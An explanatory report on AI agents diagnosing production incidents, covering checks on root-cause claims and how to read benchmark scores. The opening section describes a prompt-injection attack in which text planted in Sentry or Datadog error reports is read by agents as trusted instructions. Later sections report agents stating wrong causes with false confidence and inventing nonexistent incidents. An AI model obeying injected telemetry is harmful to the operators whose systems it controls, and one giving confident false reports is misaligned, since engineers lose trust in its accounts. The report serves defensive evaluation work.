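When Tenet reported its attack on June 3, Sentry declined to fix the underlying cause and called the problem "technically not defensible", according to The Next Web. Pinggy explains that Sentry meant it can't defend against the attack at the point where reports arrive, because real error messages can also contain code.

Tenet Security blames both the models and Sentry's MCP server, which returns strangers' text as if it were trusted output. It concludes that the only place left to catch the attack is where the agent runs. Jeff Brown, an outside adviser quoted in IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), also puts the duty on operators. He advises them to treat Datadog and Sentry "as open to anyone" and limit what an agent may do with what it reads there.

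The best argument for holding operators responsible is that they decide which tools to combine. In SecurityWeek, Tenet gives the example of an agent that reads from Datadog and controls Kubernetes, which runs a company's services. Datadog cannot take away the agent's access to Kubernetes, but the operator can.

Despite Sentry's position, the platforms still have some responsibility to act. Sentry cannot know whether an error report is true, but it knows which parts arrived through a public key. Its MCP server could return those parts in separate, labelled fields and remove formatting that makes them look like Sentry's own advice. Labels would not protect an agent that ignores them, but a program like AIOpsShield could use them to replace the untrusted text without first finding the fields with a marker. Engineers could also use them to see which evidence a stranger could have written.

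## Checking a root-cause claim before acting on it

An agent can report a wrong cause even when nobody has tampered with the telemetry. The most harmful report is a false-confident claim, a wrong root cause stated without the doubt that the evidence warrants. If the agent reports only that the database failed, an engineer may spend an hour on a healthy database while customers still cannot pay. The engineer would know what to check next if the report said that the database probably failed but that the agent could not see its disk.

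### A lost cache that looked like a shortage of servers

Palcuie, the Anthropic reliability engineer, describes a wrong claim that Claude repeatedly makes about its own servers. To answer a prompt, the servers process all of it once and save the intermediate results in a cache, so they don't start again for each new word. This cache breaks easily. When it does, the servers have to reprocess many prompts, and a graph shows requests roughly doubling just as errors appear. When asked to explain the graph, Claude says demand has grown and recommends adding servers.

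The lost cache causes both lines to rise. More servers might absorb the load, but the cache would still be broken. Palcuie has corrected Claude on this six or seven times. He says a note in Claude's standing instructions helps with this kind of incident, but that Claude will still confuse correlation with causation in others. He also expects a new colleague to accept the capacity explanation immediately.

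The same talk also describes a successful diagnosis. On New Year's Eve, some requests to Claude Opus 4.5 were failing, and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. Claude traced the errors to the image-processing code and noticed that the failing requests, which came from about 200 accounts, each contained exactly 22 images. It then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way, most of them still unused, and concluded that the real problem was fraud, whereas Palcuie would have stopped after reporting a bug.

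The difference may be that in the fraud case, each query returned a new fact that the explanation had to fit. In the cache case, Claude explained one graph and did not look for a cause outside it. Both accounts are one engineer's anecdotes, but Palcuie works for the company that makes Claude and has little reason to exaggerate its failures.

### How agents arrive at a wrong cause

In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in 5,000 investigations of 500 failures in a test application for booking train tickets. They caused the failures on purpose, a method called fault injection, so that the true causes were known. Nine agent designs running on the model Qwen 3.5 named the right service in 42.6% to 79.6% of cases. One of these designs, ThinkDepth.ai, reached 90.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

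The researchers then read all 154 failed ThinkDepth.ai runs, 50 with Sonnet and 104 with Qwen, and recorded the errors in each. The table shows the most relevant errors, and a run could contain several.

| Error | Share of Sonnet's failed runs | Share of Qwen's failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Confused the calling service with the one it called | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Claimed a link between two services without testing it | 54.0% | 68.3% |
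| Blamed the loudest anomaly | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Treated silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Kept an early hypothesis despite later evidence against it | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Made no comparison with a healthy period | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| Did not check that the cause came before the symptom | 4.0% | 8.7% |

Agents often mistake a symptom for the cause because the service that logs an error is not always the one that broke, as with the telescope shop's frontend. In one run that Lu and colleagues describe, the agent reached the faulty service but never looked at its metrics. It then went back to the symptom and reported the affected service as the cause.

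Sonnet mostly misread evidence it had collected, while Qwen more often failed to collect it. An engineer checking a report from a stronger model should therefore consider that the agent may have drawn the wrong conclusion from genuine, relevant data.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) found low accuracy even on an easier version of the task, in which six open-weight models received ready-made alerts from a single fault and information about how the system's parts were connected. Over 48,000 runs on two test applications, one of the best model's three guesses gave the correct location and type of fault in at most 36% of runs on the smaller application and 9% on the larger.

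GPT-5 then checked 3,073 of these investigations against a list of 16 reasoning failures and found about five in each. Four were most strongly associated with wrong answers: settling on one hypothesis too early, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a claim that later evidence contradicted. When any of these was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. This may be partly because hard cases lead to both muddled reasoning and wrong answers.

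The models that Riddell and colleagues tested are old, and the largest had 104 billion parameters, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate current agents are. But Lu and colleagues found some of the same problems in newer models, including sticking to an early hypothesis in about 30% of failed runs.

### Right answers reached by a wrong path

An agent can also name the right service for the wrong reasons. Lu and colleagues asked each agent to list the services the fault affected and the links along which it spread. They scored both lists from 0 to 1 against a path they had checked by hand. When ThinkDepth.ai named the right cause, it scored about 0.82 on services and about 0.67 on links. Switching its model from Qwen to Sonnet raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points but left its link score almost unchanged. Part of the shortfall may be harmless, because a fault can spread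 along several paths and an agent may report only one.

OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark that labels each step from cause to symptom, shows a similar gap. Lu and colleagues report that agents identified a correct service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path only 61.5% of the time. If both figures are shares of all runs, at least 19% of the correct answers lacked a verified path. The two studies share several authors, so they are not fully independent.

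The harm from a wrong explanation depends on what the engineer does next. Suppose the telescope shop's payment service fails because its cache is full. An agent correctly identifies the payment service but wrongly reports that the currency service overloaded it. The engineer can still call the right team, but if they act on the explanation, they may restart the currency service and leave the payment cache full.

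### Incidents invented in a healthy system

Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, asked four agents three questions about a healthy copy of OpenTelemetry's demonstration shop. One was whether the shop had any active incidents. The other two mentioned a checkout alert and asked how far the problem had spread and what had caused it. OpenAI's Codex and the operations agent HolmesGPT running on Claude Sonnet each described a nonexistent incident in two of their three answers. Claude Code and HolmesGPT running on a Gemini model invented none.

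The false explanations used real telemetry. Codex blamed connection errors on a service that had restarted 74 minutes earlier. HolmesGPT tried to test a connection, but the command-line program it needed was missing. It took its own failed test as proof that the checkout service was down and described a failure across several services. In another answer, it blamed the alert on real security errors unrelated to checkout.

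Claude Code gave correct answers but took an average of 348 seconds per question on the healthy system, compared with 92 seconds when the researchers had broken the payment service. An agent looking for a fault can stop when it finds one, but a healthy system has no fault to find, and the longer the agent searches, the more odd but harmless records it will find.

Dalal and colleagues work for Causely, which sells the remedy they tested, a continuously updated model of a system's services and likely causes. Agents invented an incident in four of 12 answers without it and one of 12 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The company's headline improvement in root-cause accuracy, from 75% to 100%, was from nine correct answers out of 12 to all 12. The agents also ran on cheaper language models.

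The study's breakdown by question type implies that at least three of the four invented incidents came in reply to questions that mentioned an alert. The study therefore mainly shows that agents can accept a false alarm as true. This is still a realistic weakness, since investigations usually start with an alert. *ORCA-Bench*, from Traversal, another company in this market, reports that even leading models named an implausible cause in up to 40% of incidents.

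### How far to trust an agent's stated confidence

If an agent attached an accurate probability to each claim, engineers could act on the likely ones and check the rest. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims it gives an 80% chance are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of claims with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

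Suppose an agent makes 100 claims. It states 90% confidence in 50 of them and gets 35 right (70%). It states 70% confidence in the other 50 and gets 25 right (50%). The calibration error is 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.50 − 0.70| = 0.20. The agent overstates its confidence by 20 percentage points at both levels, but its scores are still useful for ranking because the claims it is more confident in are right more often.

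*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three methods on agents generally, and with all three, stated confidence consistently exceeded the actual success rate. The scores still helped to rank answers. One proposed explanation for the overconfidence is that agents tend to justify an action they have already chosen. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the evidence on language models as a whole as mixed, and cites a finding that training a model on human feedback can make its stated confidence less reliable.

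There is less evidence about root cause analysis in particular. *PACE-LM* (2023) proposed using GPT-4, now a very old model, to estimate how much confidence each predicted cause of a cloud incident deserves. The larger 2026 studies by Riddell, Lu and their colleagues measured accuracy and reasoning errors but did not compare accuracy with stated confidence.

A company can test whether an agent's confidence scores match its accuracy by recording the agent's confidence in each claim and whether the claim turned out to be right. Until then, it can reasonably use the scores to decide which claim to check first, but it should still check claims marked "90% confident". Good calibration alone would not justify skipping the check either. An agent that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every claim has a calibration error of zero, but its scores don't help distinguish right claims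 from wrong ones.

### Five checks, in order

The checks below are ordered roughly from the easiest to the most disruptive. The agent can run the queries for the first four, but a person should read the results before any change that would be hard to undo.

#### Did the suspected cause come first?

In the telescope shop, the payment service's cache filled for hours, and the errors began when it reached its limit. That order is consistent with the full cache causing the errors and rules out the reverse. The engineer should also confirm that the symptom is still present. This check would have exposed the invented incidents in the healthy shop.

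Timing alone is weak evidence of cause, because many things happen before any failure. Comparing the failure with a healthy period helps. If the suspected cause was also present at the same time last week, when orders succeeded, it probably isn't enough to explain the failure. The order of events can also be unclear. A metric recorded once a minute can't show which of two events ten seconds apart came first, and in Palcuie's graph, the requests and errors rose together.

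#### Does a dependency link the cause to the symptom?

A fault spreads through a connection, such as a call between services or a machine they share. For a call, the engineer can open the trace of a failed request and see whether the error or delay began in the called service. This check deserves the most care, because over half of the failed runs in Lu and colleagues' study claimed a link without testing it, and even more of them mixed up the caller and the called service.

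Traces don't show every connection. In one test incident, a slow disk on a database's storage machine appeared only as slow responses in the services that depended on it. The agent named an advertising service that was always noisy as the cause and never checked the storage machine. Riddell and colleagues likewise found that models given alerts from traces concentrated on calls and ignored other links, such as which machine a service ran on. Removing those alerts often improved the diagnosis. The engineer therefore also needs a map of machines and storage.

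#### What would the data show if the claim were false?

This check means looking for evidence against the claim. In SigNoz's example, an engineer would compare gold and silver customers' payments. If the claim is that Claude's servers are short of capacity, an engineer could check whether users are sending more prompts than before. If they aren't, the extra work must come from somewhere else, and a lost cache becomes a good candidate.

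*Diviner* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failures in large infrastructure, warns that a timeout, a refused query, a partial response or a wrong time range is not evidence that a symptom is absent. The enforced log filter in Grafana's MCP server can mislead an agent in the same way. Before an agent treats an empty result as evidence, it should confirm that the same query returns records for a period when the service was working.

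#### Does an independent source agree?

A second source helps check a root-cause claim only if it could have shown the claim to be wrong. An error in the payment service's log and a copy of it in the frontend's log count as one observation. A rising cache size in the payment service's metrics is separate evidence, because it does not depend on the wording of either log. If the only support for a claim is text that an outsider could have written, the agent should treat the claim as unconfirmed.

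Asking the same model to reconsider its claim does not provide an independent check. *Diviner* cites research showing that self-correction can reduce accuracy when the model receives no new evidence. A second model is more independent, but it may well repeat the first model's error if it reads the same misleading log lines.

#### Can a reversible test settle it?

If a recent release may be the cause and rollbacks are easy, Palcuie recommends undoing the release and checking whether the errors fall. This can be faster than further analysis, and it ends the incident if the suspicion is right. Turning off one new feature or moving a small share of traffic to another region can also test a suspected cause. A read-only agent can only propose such a test and state what result would count against its claim.

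However, the errors may stop for a different reason. Rolling back the telescope shop's payment service would also restart it, which would empty the cache. Orders would succeed again even if the release had not caused the problem. To test the claim, the engineer would have to keep watching for at least four or five hours, because the cache took that long to fill.

### How much built-in checks help

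Lu and colleagues used their list of errors to build DiagGuard, an add-on for existing agents. It gives the agent an overview of the available data before its first query, and makes it follow a checklist before investigating and again before answering. The researchers tested it on two other benchmarks, with six agent designs and two models.

Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The smallest gain was two more right answers out of 57, and the largest came from an agent that had been right in only 3.5% of cases. The best evidence is a test in which ThinkDepth.ai, running on the model Doubao, attempted 400 incidents five times each. Its average accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%, and the cost per incident rose from $0.09 to $0.16. The written checks alone raised accuracy to 47.6%.

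These checks probably worked better than plain self-correction because they led the agent to collect more evidence. With the written checks alone, the average investigation grew from about 14 rounds of queries to 19. The agent was still wrong in nearly half of the incidents. DiagGuard did not significantly reduce one of the main errors, confusing the two sides of a call, so an engineer should still check the direction of each link.

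### Requiring cited queries and allowing "unknown"

An engineer can run these checks quickly only if the report shows its evidence. In *STAR* (2026), a framework for diagnosing and repairing such agents' mistakes, each piece of evidence has an identifier, and every hypothesis must cite its supporting evidence by identifier. The final report also lists small tests that could verify each candidate cause. For a production agent, each citation should include the query, the time range and the number of records returned, so an engineer can see whether the agent searched the right period and whether a limit cut off the results.

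A root-cause claim can cite real data that don't support it. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing each hypothesis into smaller claims. Other agents examine the evidence and label each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence. A hypothesis's score is the number of supporting verdicts minus the number of contradicting ones.

In the telescope shop, the hypothesis "the payment cache is full" might include three claims: that the cache reached its limit, that errors began at that moment, and that the failed requests needed the cache. If the evidence supports the first two but is insufficient to judge the third, the score is 2 − 0 = 2. A rival hypothesis with one supported and one contradicted claim scores 1 − 1 = 0. The score only ranks the hypotheses and is not a probability, and dividing a hypothesis into more claims can raise its score.

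The system can end an investigation as resolved, provisionally resolved, in need of more evidence, or stalled. A stalled case still produces a report with the best current hypothesis, the alternatives, the conflicting evidence and the next checks. An on-call engineer could start from that report, which makes it far more useful than a result of "unknown".

Bi and colleagues tested this system on 66 real incidents against a version without the structured record. With the record, the score for the final answer rose from 51.0 to 57.7 out of 100, and the score for the investigation rose from 44.0 to 50.5. The system closed 62 cases instead of 65 and took an average of 457 seconds instead of 316. They describe the three extra open cases as better-calibrated caution, but three cases are too few to establish that, and the overall scores do not show whether closing them would have produced wrong answers.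 The scores also came from a language model, which used reference accounts that may contain errors.

Many tests discourage an agent from answering "unknown". If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or no answer earns zero, guessing never lowers the score. Riddell and colleagues required three hypotheses per failure and noticed that models often gave weak second and third ones. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) points out that the original OpenRCA benchmark tells every system how many root causes to find.

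Suppose a correct root-cause claim saves B minutes, a wrong one wastes C minutes, and an answer of "unknown" does neither. If a claim has probability p of being right, the agent should report it only if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently if p is greater than C / (B + C). If a correct claim saves 20 minutes and a wrong one wastes 60, the threshold is 60 / 80, or 75%. An agent that overstates its confidence by 20 points would then report claims whose chance of being right is as low as 55%.

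*I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that current models can state low confidence and still fail to decline when they should, so giving a model permission to answer "unknown" may not be enough. A program outside the model can enforce a simpler rule, such as entering any report with no tested dependency into the ticket as a hypothesis.

Palcuie's team uses a similar rule when Claude drafts a postmortem, the written account of an incident after it ends. Claude inserts a to-do for a person wherever it is uncertain, and the document becomes official only after people have resolved every to-do. Palcuie says this works imperfectly, and people still have to review the whole draft, because Claude adds no to-do where it is confident but wrong.

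### What a check does to 100 claims

Suppose an agent makes 100 root-cause claims, of which 60 are right. A check rejects 70% of the wrong claims but also 10% of the right ones. It removes 28 of the 40 wrong claims and 6 of the 60 right ones. That leaves 54 right and 12 wrong, so about 82% of the remaining claims are right.

The same check has different effects on different agents:

| Right claims before the check | Right claims left | Wrong claims left | Share of remaining claims that are right | Right claims among those rejected |
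|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 of 100 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 50% | 2.5 of 55 |
| 60 of 100 | 54 | 12 | 82% | 6 of 34 |
| 90 of 100 | 81 | 3 | 96% | 9 of 16 |

Half of the weakest agent's claims that pass the check are still wrong. Most of the strongest agent's rejected claims are right, so a rejected claim should return to the investigation as an open hypothesis. Discarding it could delay the repair.

The 70% and 10% are assumptions, so a company has to measure its own rates on past incidents whose causes it knows. It should give the person or program doing the check only the evidence available during the incident. As *Diviner* notes, postmortems often mix that evidence with later conclusions, and some incidents never get a definitive cause. Small samples also leave a wide margin of error. If a check rejects 28 of 40 wrong claims, its true rejection rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 82%.

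If the two checks' errors were independent, a second check with the same rates would leave about 49 right claims and four wrong ones, raising the share of right claims from 82% to 93%. But two checks that rely on the same log, or the same mistaken idea of which service calls which, will tend to pass the same wrong claims. A second check therefore adds most when it uses a different kind of evidence, for example by checking a metric after a trace or running a reversible test after both.

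## Reading benchmark scores for automated incident diagnosis

A company that has not yet measured its own agent has to start from published scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test incidents with known causes. In 2026, the best score is 10% on one benchmark's hardest questions and 89% on another benchmark. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the agent is given and which answers count as correct.

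### How a benchmark is made

A benchmark needs incidents, telemetry from each incident, a question and an answer key. The incidents come from fault injection or past failures. Fault injection makes the answer key certain, but the faults tend to be ones a tool can switch on, such as an overloaded processor or a blocked connection. Past failures are more varied, but the answer key depends on what engineers concluded at the time.

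Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *OpenRCA* from 1,753 failure records that earlier competitions had published, covering a telecom database, a bank and an online market. They cut down the larger collections so that no system dominated, which left 412 records. Three engineers then checked whether the telemetry could reveal the labelled cause, and removed another 77. The remaining 335 failures come with 68 GB of logs, metrics and traces.

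Each OpenRCA question gives the agent a half-hour window and the number of failures in it. The agent must name the faulty component, the reason, the start time, or some combination of these. The prompt lists every possible component and reason, which an on-call engineer never gets. Even with these lists, a blind guess at both component and reason would be right only about once in 112 tries for the bank and once in 840 for the market, according to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*.

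OpenRCA's telemetry is a set of recorded files. Other benchmarks let the agent query monitoring tools, as it would at work.

### One answer under three scoring rules

Suppose payments in the telescope shop began to fail at 14:05 because the payment service's cache was full. If an agent reports that the payment service ran short of memory at 14:05, the agent has the right component and time but the wrong reason.

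OpenRCA's main score uses exact match, which requires every requested element to be right, so this answer scores 0. With partial credit, it scores 2/3. The benchmark ITBench-AA scores only the list of components that the agent names as causes. An agent that misses any true cause scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the share of named causes that are right, which here is 1/1.

The table adds two other answers to the same question.

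| Agent's answer | Exact match | Partial credit | ITBench-AA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service, memory shortage, 14:05 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Frontend, full cache, 14:05 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Payment service and frontend, both with a full cache at 14:05 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The top two answers get the same partial credit, although only one of them points the engineer to the right service. The last answer gets none because OpenRCA gives zero when an answer lists the wrong number of causes.

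ITBench-AA's scoring rule suits a team that wants a short list of suspected causes, because padding the list lowers the score. The rule is harsh when an incident has two causes, because an agent that finds only one gets zero, even though an engineer could have started repairs with that answer.

"Partial" also has two meanings. Xu and colleagues use it for the share of answers with at least one correct element, while *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* uses it for the average fraction of correct elements. The agent's answer about the payment service would score 1 under the first definition and 0.67 under the second, so the two columns are not comparable.

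A benchmark score also depends on the mix of questions. In the original OpenRCA test, the best agent correctly answered 16.8% of questions about one element, 9.1% of those about two, and none of those about all three.

### OpenRCA's scores since January 2025

That agent was RCA-Agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. RCA-Agent uses one model to direct the investigation and another to write the code that searches the data. Microsoft's official leaderboard, *OpenRCA* (2025), lists this combination at 11.34%, or 38 of 335 failures. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* leaderboard, last updated in June 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%.

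*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, August 2026) reports newer scores for models tested in general-purpose coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex. The researchers also built OpsHarness, an add-on that learns from past diagnoses.

| Date | Model and agent | Fully correct | Failures tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RCA-Agent | 11.3% | All 335 |
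| June 2026 (listed) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% | OpenRCA |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.2, RCA-Agent | 22.1% | All 335 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5, RCA-Agent | 31.8% | Latest fifth |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5, Codex | 44.9% | Latest fifth |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.2, Codex | 46.1% | Latest fifth |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5, Codex with OpsHarness | 58.0% | Latest fifth |

The July figure combines the per-system results in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, which add up to 74 of 335. The three RCA-Agent rows show the effect of better models most clearly, because the agent's design stayed the same while its score nearly tripled.

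The August scores are not directly comparable with the others because Huang and colleagues tested only the latest 20% of failures in each system and gave the three systems equal weight in the average. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 54.5% on telecom, 57.1% on the bank and 23.2% on the market. Weighting these scores by the number of failures in the full benchmark would lower its average from 44.9% to about 42%. The telecom test has only 11 failures, so one more right answer there would raise the overall average by three points.

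### How knowledge of the system raises a score

OpsHarness gains most of its advantage by learning how one system fails. After each diagnosis, it receives the true cause and proposes new rules, for example that a certain database count is too noisy to rely on. It adopts a rule only if the rule improves results on the cases that prompted it and doesn't worsen them on a separate set. With GPT-5.5, OpsHarness scored 42.6% on OpenRCA before learning from earlier failures and 58.0% afterwards.

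*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* isolates this effect by changing only the instructions. A program extracts the abnormal values from each window in advance, so GPT-5.2 always starts from the same evidence. The online market runs as two separate installations. On one, a model received the correct answers and identified the clues the agent had missed, and the researchers turned its reports into rules. On the other, those rules raised the number of solved failures from 11 to 28 out of 78 (14.1% to 35.9%).

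Removing the agent's prescribed five-step procedure while keeping the rules raised the number solved again, to 33. The procedure told the agent to favour the earliest anomaly, but a window often opens while the previous fault is still visible, so the earliest anomaly may belong to that fault. The gain from the rules is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the further gain from removing the procedure could be.

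A high score may therefore come from an agent that has already studied dozens of solved incidents from the same system. A company that installs the agent without such a history should look for the score without learned rules. The agent may improve somewhat later if the company's engineers record the true causes of incidents.

### ITBench-AA

*ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025) found that agents resolved 11.4% of its reliability-engineering scenarios. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, later worked with IBM on a version for newer models, *ITBench-AA* (2026), which describes 59 incidents in services that run on Kubernetes. Nineteen are unpublished, so a model is less likely to have seen their answers in training. The agent searches a recorded snapshot of each incident with ordinary command-line tools and attempts each incident three times.

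At the benchmark's launch in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46%. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* showed GPT-5.6 Sol at 56.2%, Step 5 Preview at 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.5%. The top two differ by 0.6 points, or about a third of one incident, so their order means little.

Longer investigations did not produce better scores at the launch. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per incident, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 and scored only 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM explain that models which investigate too much tend to name extra causes and lose points for them.

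Some of those extra causes are artefacts of the test. An agent loses points if it also names the tool that injected the fault, even though that tool did start the failure and naming it isn't bad reasoning. Most production incidents involve no such tool. A low score here may partly reflect that the agent noticed how the test worked.

### ORCA-bench and ClickHouse's earlier test

ORCA-bench comes closer to the working conditions of an on-call engineer. Traversal built it with researchers from Columbia University and Cornell Tech. It uses an online shop made up of 19 services, which produced more than 50 GB of telemetry in six days. Agents query the data through Grafana, Prometheus and other standard tools, and can read the shop's source code. The 1,079 tasks vary in how precise the first report is, how long the fault went unnoticed and how many faults overlap, and some contain no fault.

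Traversal tested five leading models but does not name them in its summary. At medium difficulty, the best model found every root cause in 25.3% of incidents. On the hardest tasks, which began with reports as vague as "users are reporting site issues", the best score was 10%. Models scored 9 to 16 percentage points lower without the source code. A company that grants access to telemetry but not code can expect some drop in accuracy, though its size will depend on how informative the logs are.

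Many of the 1,079 tasks probably share a fault, because six days is a short time for that many separate failures and the benchmark deliberately varies the wording and timing of reports. If so, the results are less certain than they would be with 1,079 unrelated incidents.

ClickHouse ran a much smaller test in 2025. InfoQ's *Report Finds LLMs Not Yet Ready to Replace SREs in Incident Management* describes how it tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, on four faults in OpenTelemetry's demonstration shop. Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 needed no help to find a payment failure linked to loyalty levels, but harder faults, including one with a cache, required hints from a person. GPT-5 did about as well as o3. An investigation cost between $0.10 and nearly $6 and took between one and 45 minutes. Four faults are too few to rank five models, and the test is now mainly of historical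 interest because all five are several generations old.

### Why the same model can score 87% elsewhere

The highest recent scores come from RCAtlas, which Bi, Zhang and colleagues built in October from 90 incidents in eight public datasets and describe in *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex named the right component first in 87.0% of cases on average, and in 88.9% with more reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra reached 86.7% on RCAtlas but is not in the top three on ITBench-AA, so it scores no more than 52.5% there.

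RCAtlas is easier in several ways. The agent receives a list of candidate components and telemetry from a healthy period just before the fault. It doesn't have to give the reason or the time. Only its first answer counts towards these scores, so naming extra suspects doesn't lower them. An answer more specific than the answer key is also accepted. The researchers also discarded incidents with unclear evidence.

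In the RCAtlas results, a random ranking of components puts the right one first 5.5% of the time. A simple statistical rule, which selects the metric that rose furthest above its normal range, scores 38.9%. An agent that scored 40% on these cases would therefore barely improve on the statistical rule, which needs no language model.

A score also measures the whole agent, not just the model. Using the same model, GPT-6 Luna, Codex scored 68.9% on RCAtlas and RCA-Agent scored 32.2%. One incident suggests why agents with fixed procedures can do badly. An inventory service stopped receiving requests, and the cart service logged that its connections were refused. Codex compared all the data from before and during the fault and found the refused connections. Another agent followed a built-in procedure that had no step for reading logs, and it blamed the cart service.

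Scores also vary between repeated runs of the same agent. Codex with GPT-6 Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three attempts at the same 90 incidents, while Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol stayed between 86.7% and 87.8%. A comparison based on a single run of a weaker model could easily rank two agents in the wrong order.

### Averages that hide the system

An overall ranking can also conceal which agent is better on which system. In Huang and colleagues' tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, RCA-Agent averaged 26.4% on OpenRCA and Claude Code averaged 25.9%. They look equal, but their results on the three systems were very different:

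| System | RCA-Agent | Claude Code | RCA-Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 9.1% | 36.4% | −27.3 points |
| Bank | 53.6% | 24.2% | +29.4 points |
| Market | 16.5% | 17.0% | −0.5 points |

Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, studied this problem with statistical methods rather than language-model agents. They ran 16 methods on 11 applications or traffic scenarios and compared each method's average lead over another with the standard deviation of that lead across systems. In the table above, the average lead is 0.5 points and the standard deviation is about 28.

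A lead in average score usually held on every system tested if it was larger than its spread, and 14 of 15 such leads did. Six of the eight leads that were smaller than their spread reversed on at least one system.

One method's lead over another on a benchmark's systems may not hold on a new system, and a company's own system is always new to the benchmark. Hu and colleagues left out each system in turn, ranked the methods on the rest, and checked whether each method still beat the one ranked just below it on the omitted system. In 8 of 36 comparisons it did not. Wide leads failed to hold about as often (4 of 19) as narrow ones (4 of 17).

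The scores can also depend on small technical details. The BARO method's score fell from 73.6% to 14.4% on a second set of recordings from the same shop, because the new data included a disk metric that BARO nearly always identified as the cause. A duplicated column heading made another method return the columns in their original order as its diagnosis, with no error message. Correcting the heading raised that method's accuracy from 43.2% to 67.2%.

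### Recorded data

Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* objects that OpenRCA uses gigabytes of files, whereas a large company may produce petabytes of telemetry a day. An agent working on files never has to wait for a slow query or choose which store to search. The files also omit deployments, configuration changes and feature flags, which often show what caused a real incident. Because the data is recorded, the agent also cannot roll back a release to see whether the errors stop.

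Recordings give every agent exactly the same evidence, and anyone can repeat the test. An agent cannot intervene in a recording, but this matters less for a read-only agent, which could not undo a release in production either. The missing deployment records are a more serious gap. They make the test harder than real work, while the smaller amount of data makes it easier, so it is difficult to say whether the scores are too high or too low.

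### Doubtful answer keys

Some labelled causes may be impossible to find. Traversal describes an OpenRCA failure whose labelled cause is high memory use on a database server, but memory use was about 98% before, during and after the supposed fault. In another case, 13 components behaved abnormally, and the one labelled as the cause had fewer anomalies than many of the others.

These are three or so chosen examples out of 335, so they don't show how common the problem is. A more systematic audit, in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, covers the 70 failures from one of the market's installations. The labelled component had abnormal metrics in 69 of them. But the audit started from the known answer, so it shows that evidence existed but doesn't show that the evidence pointed to one component. In 26 of the 70 cases, another fault occurred in the same half-hour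 window.

Bi and colleagues screened 542 incidents across datasets for RCAtlas and rejected 194 (36%), which gives a rough idea of how common flawed incidents are. In 69 cases the supposedly healthy period was not clean, and in 56 neither a language model nor an automatic check could find any sign of the fault. An agent can only guess when there is no sign of the fault, so a perfect score on an unscreened benchmark may be impossible. However, real incidents sometimes leave poor evidence, so a benchmark that excludes them will overstate the agent's ability.

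### Benchmarks from companies that sell agents

Traversal concludes from ORCA-bench that better models alone will not be enough and that companies need purpose-built systems. It sells purpose-built incident agents, so low scores for ordinary models help its case. ClickHouse, which called for better context and tools after its own test, sells a database for telemetry.

This is a reason to check the work rather than dismiss it, because Traversal has published the benchmark for others to run, expert engineers validated the answers, and human judges agreed almost perfectly with the automatic scoring. The conclusion about purpose-built systems is less well supported than the scores. On RCAtlas, plain Codex beat all five published specialist agents, but Bi and colleagues did not test Traversal's product or any other commercial one.

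Traversal also argues that agents would probably do worse in real companies than on ORCA-bench, and the larger size of real systems supports this. But it notes that the tested agents had no knowledge of the organisation or its past incidents. The gains from learned rules on OpenRCA suggest that this makes the benchmark harder than a well-prepared deployment.

### Building a test set from past incidents

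A company can answer most of these objections by testing an agent on its own incidents. Thirty-five cases are enough for a useful start:

| Kind of case | Number | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Known cause, with evidence in the telemetry | 20 | The component and the cause |
| Known cause, with key evidence missing | 5 | "Unknown", and what data is missing |
| False alarm or normal period | 10 | No fault |

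Cases without a fault are easy to leave out of a test set. Every OpenRCA and RCAtlas case contains a fault, so those benchmarks don't penalize an agent that always reports a failure. False alarms from the on-call records are the best source of fault-free cases, because they include the misleading alert. The team can also add a few quiet periods with an invented complaint that the site seems slow. It should report results on fault-free cases separately, since an agent that always answered "no fault" would get 10 of 35 right in a combined score.

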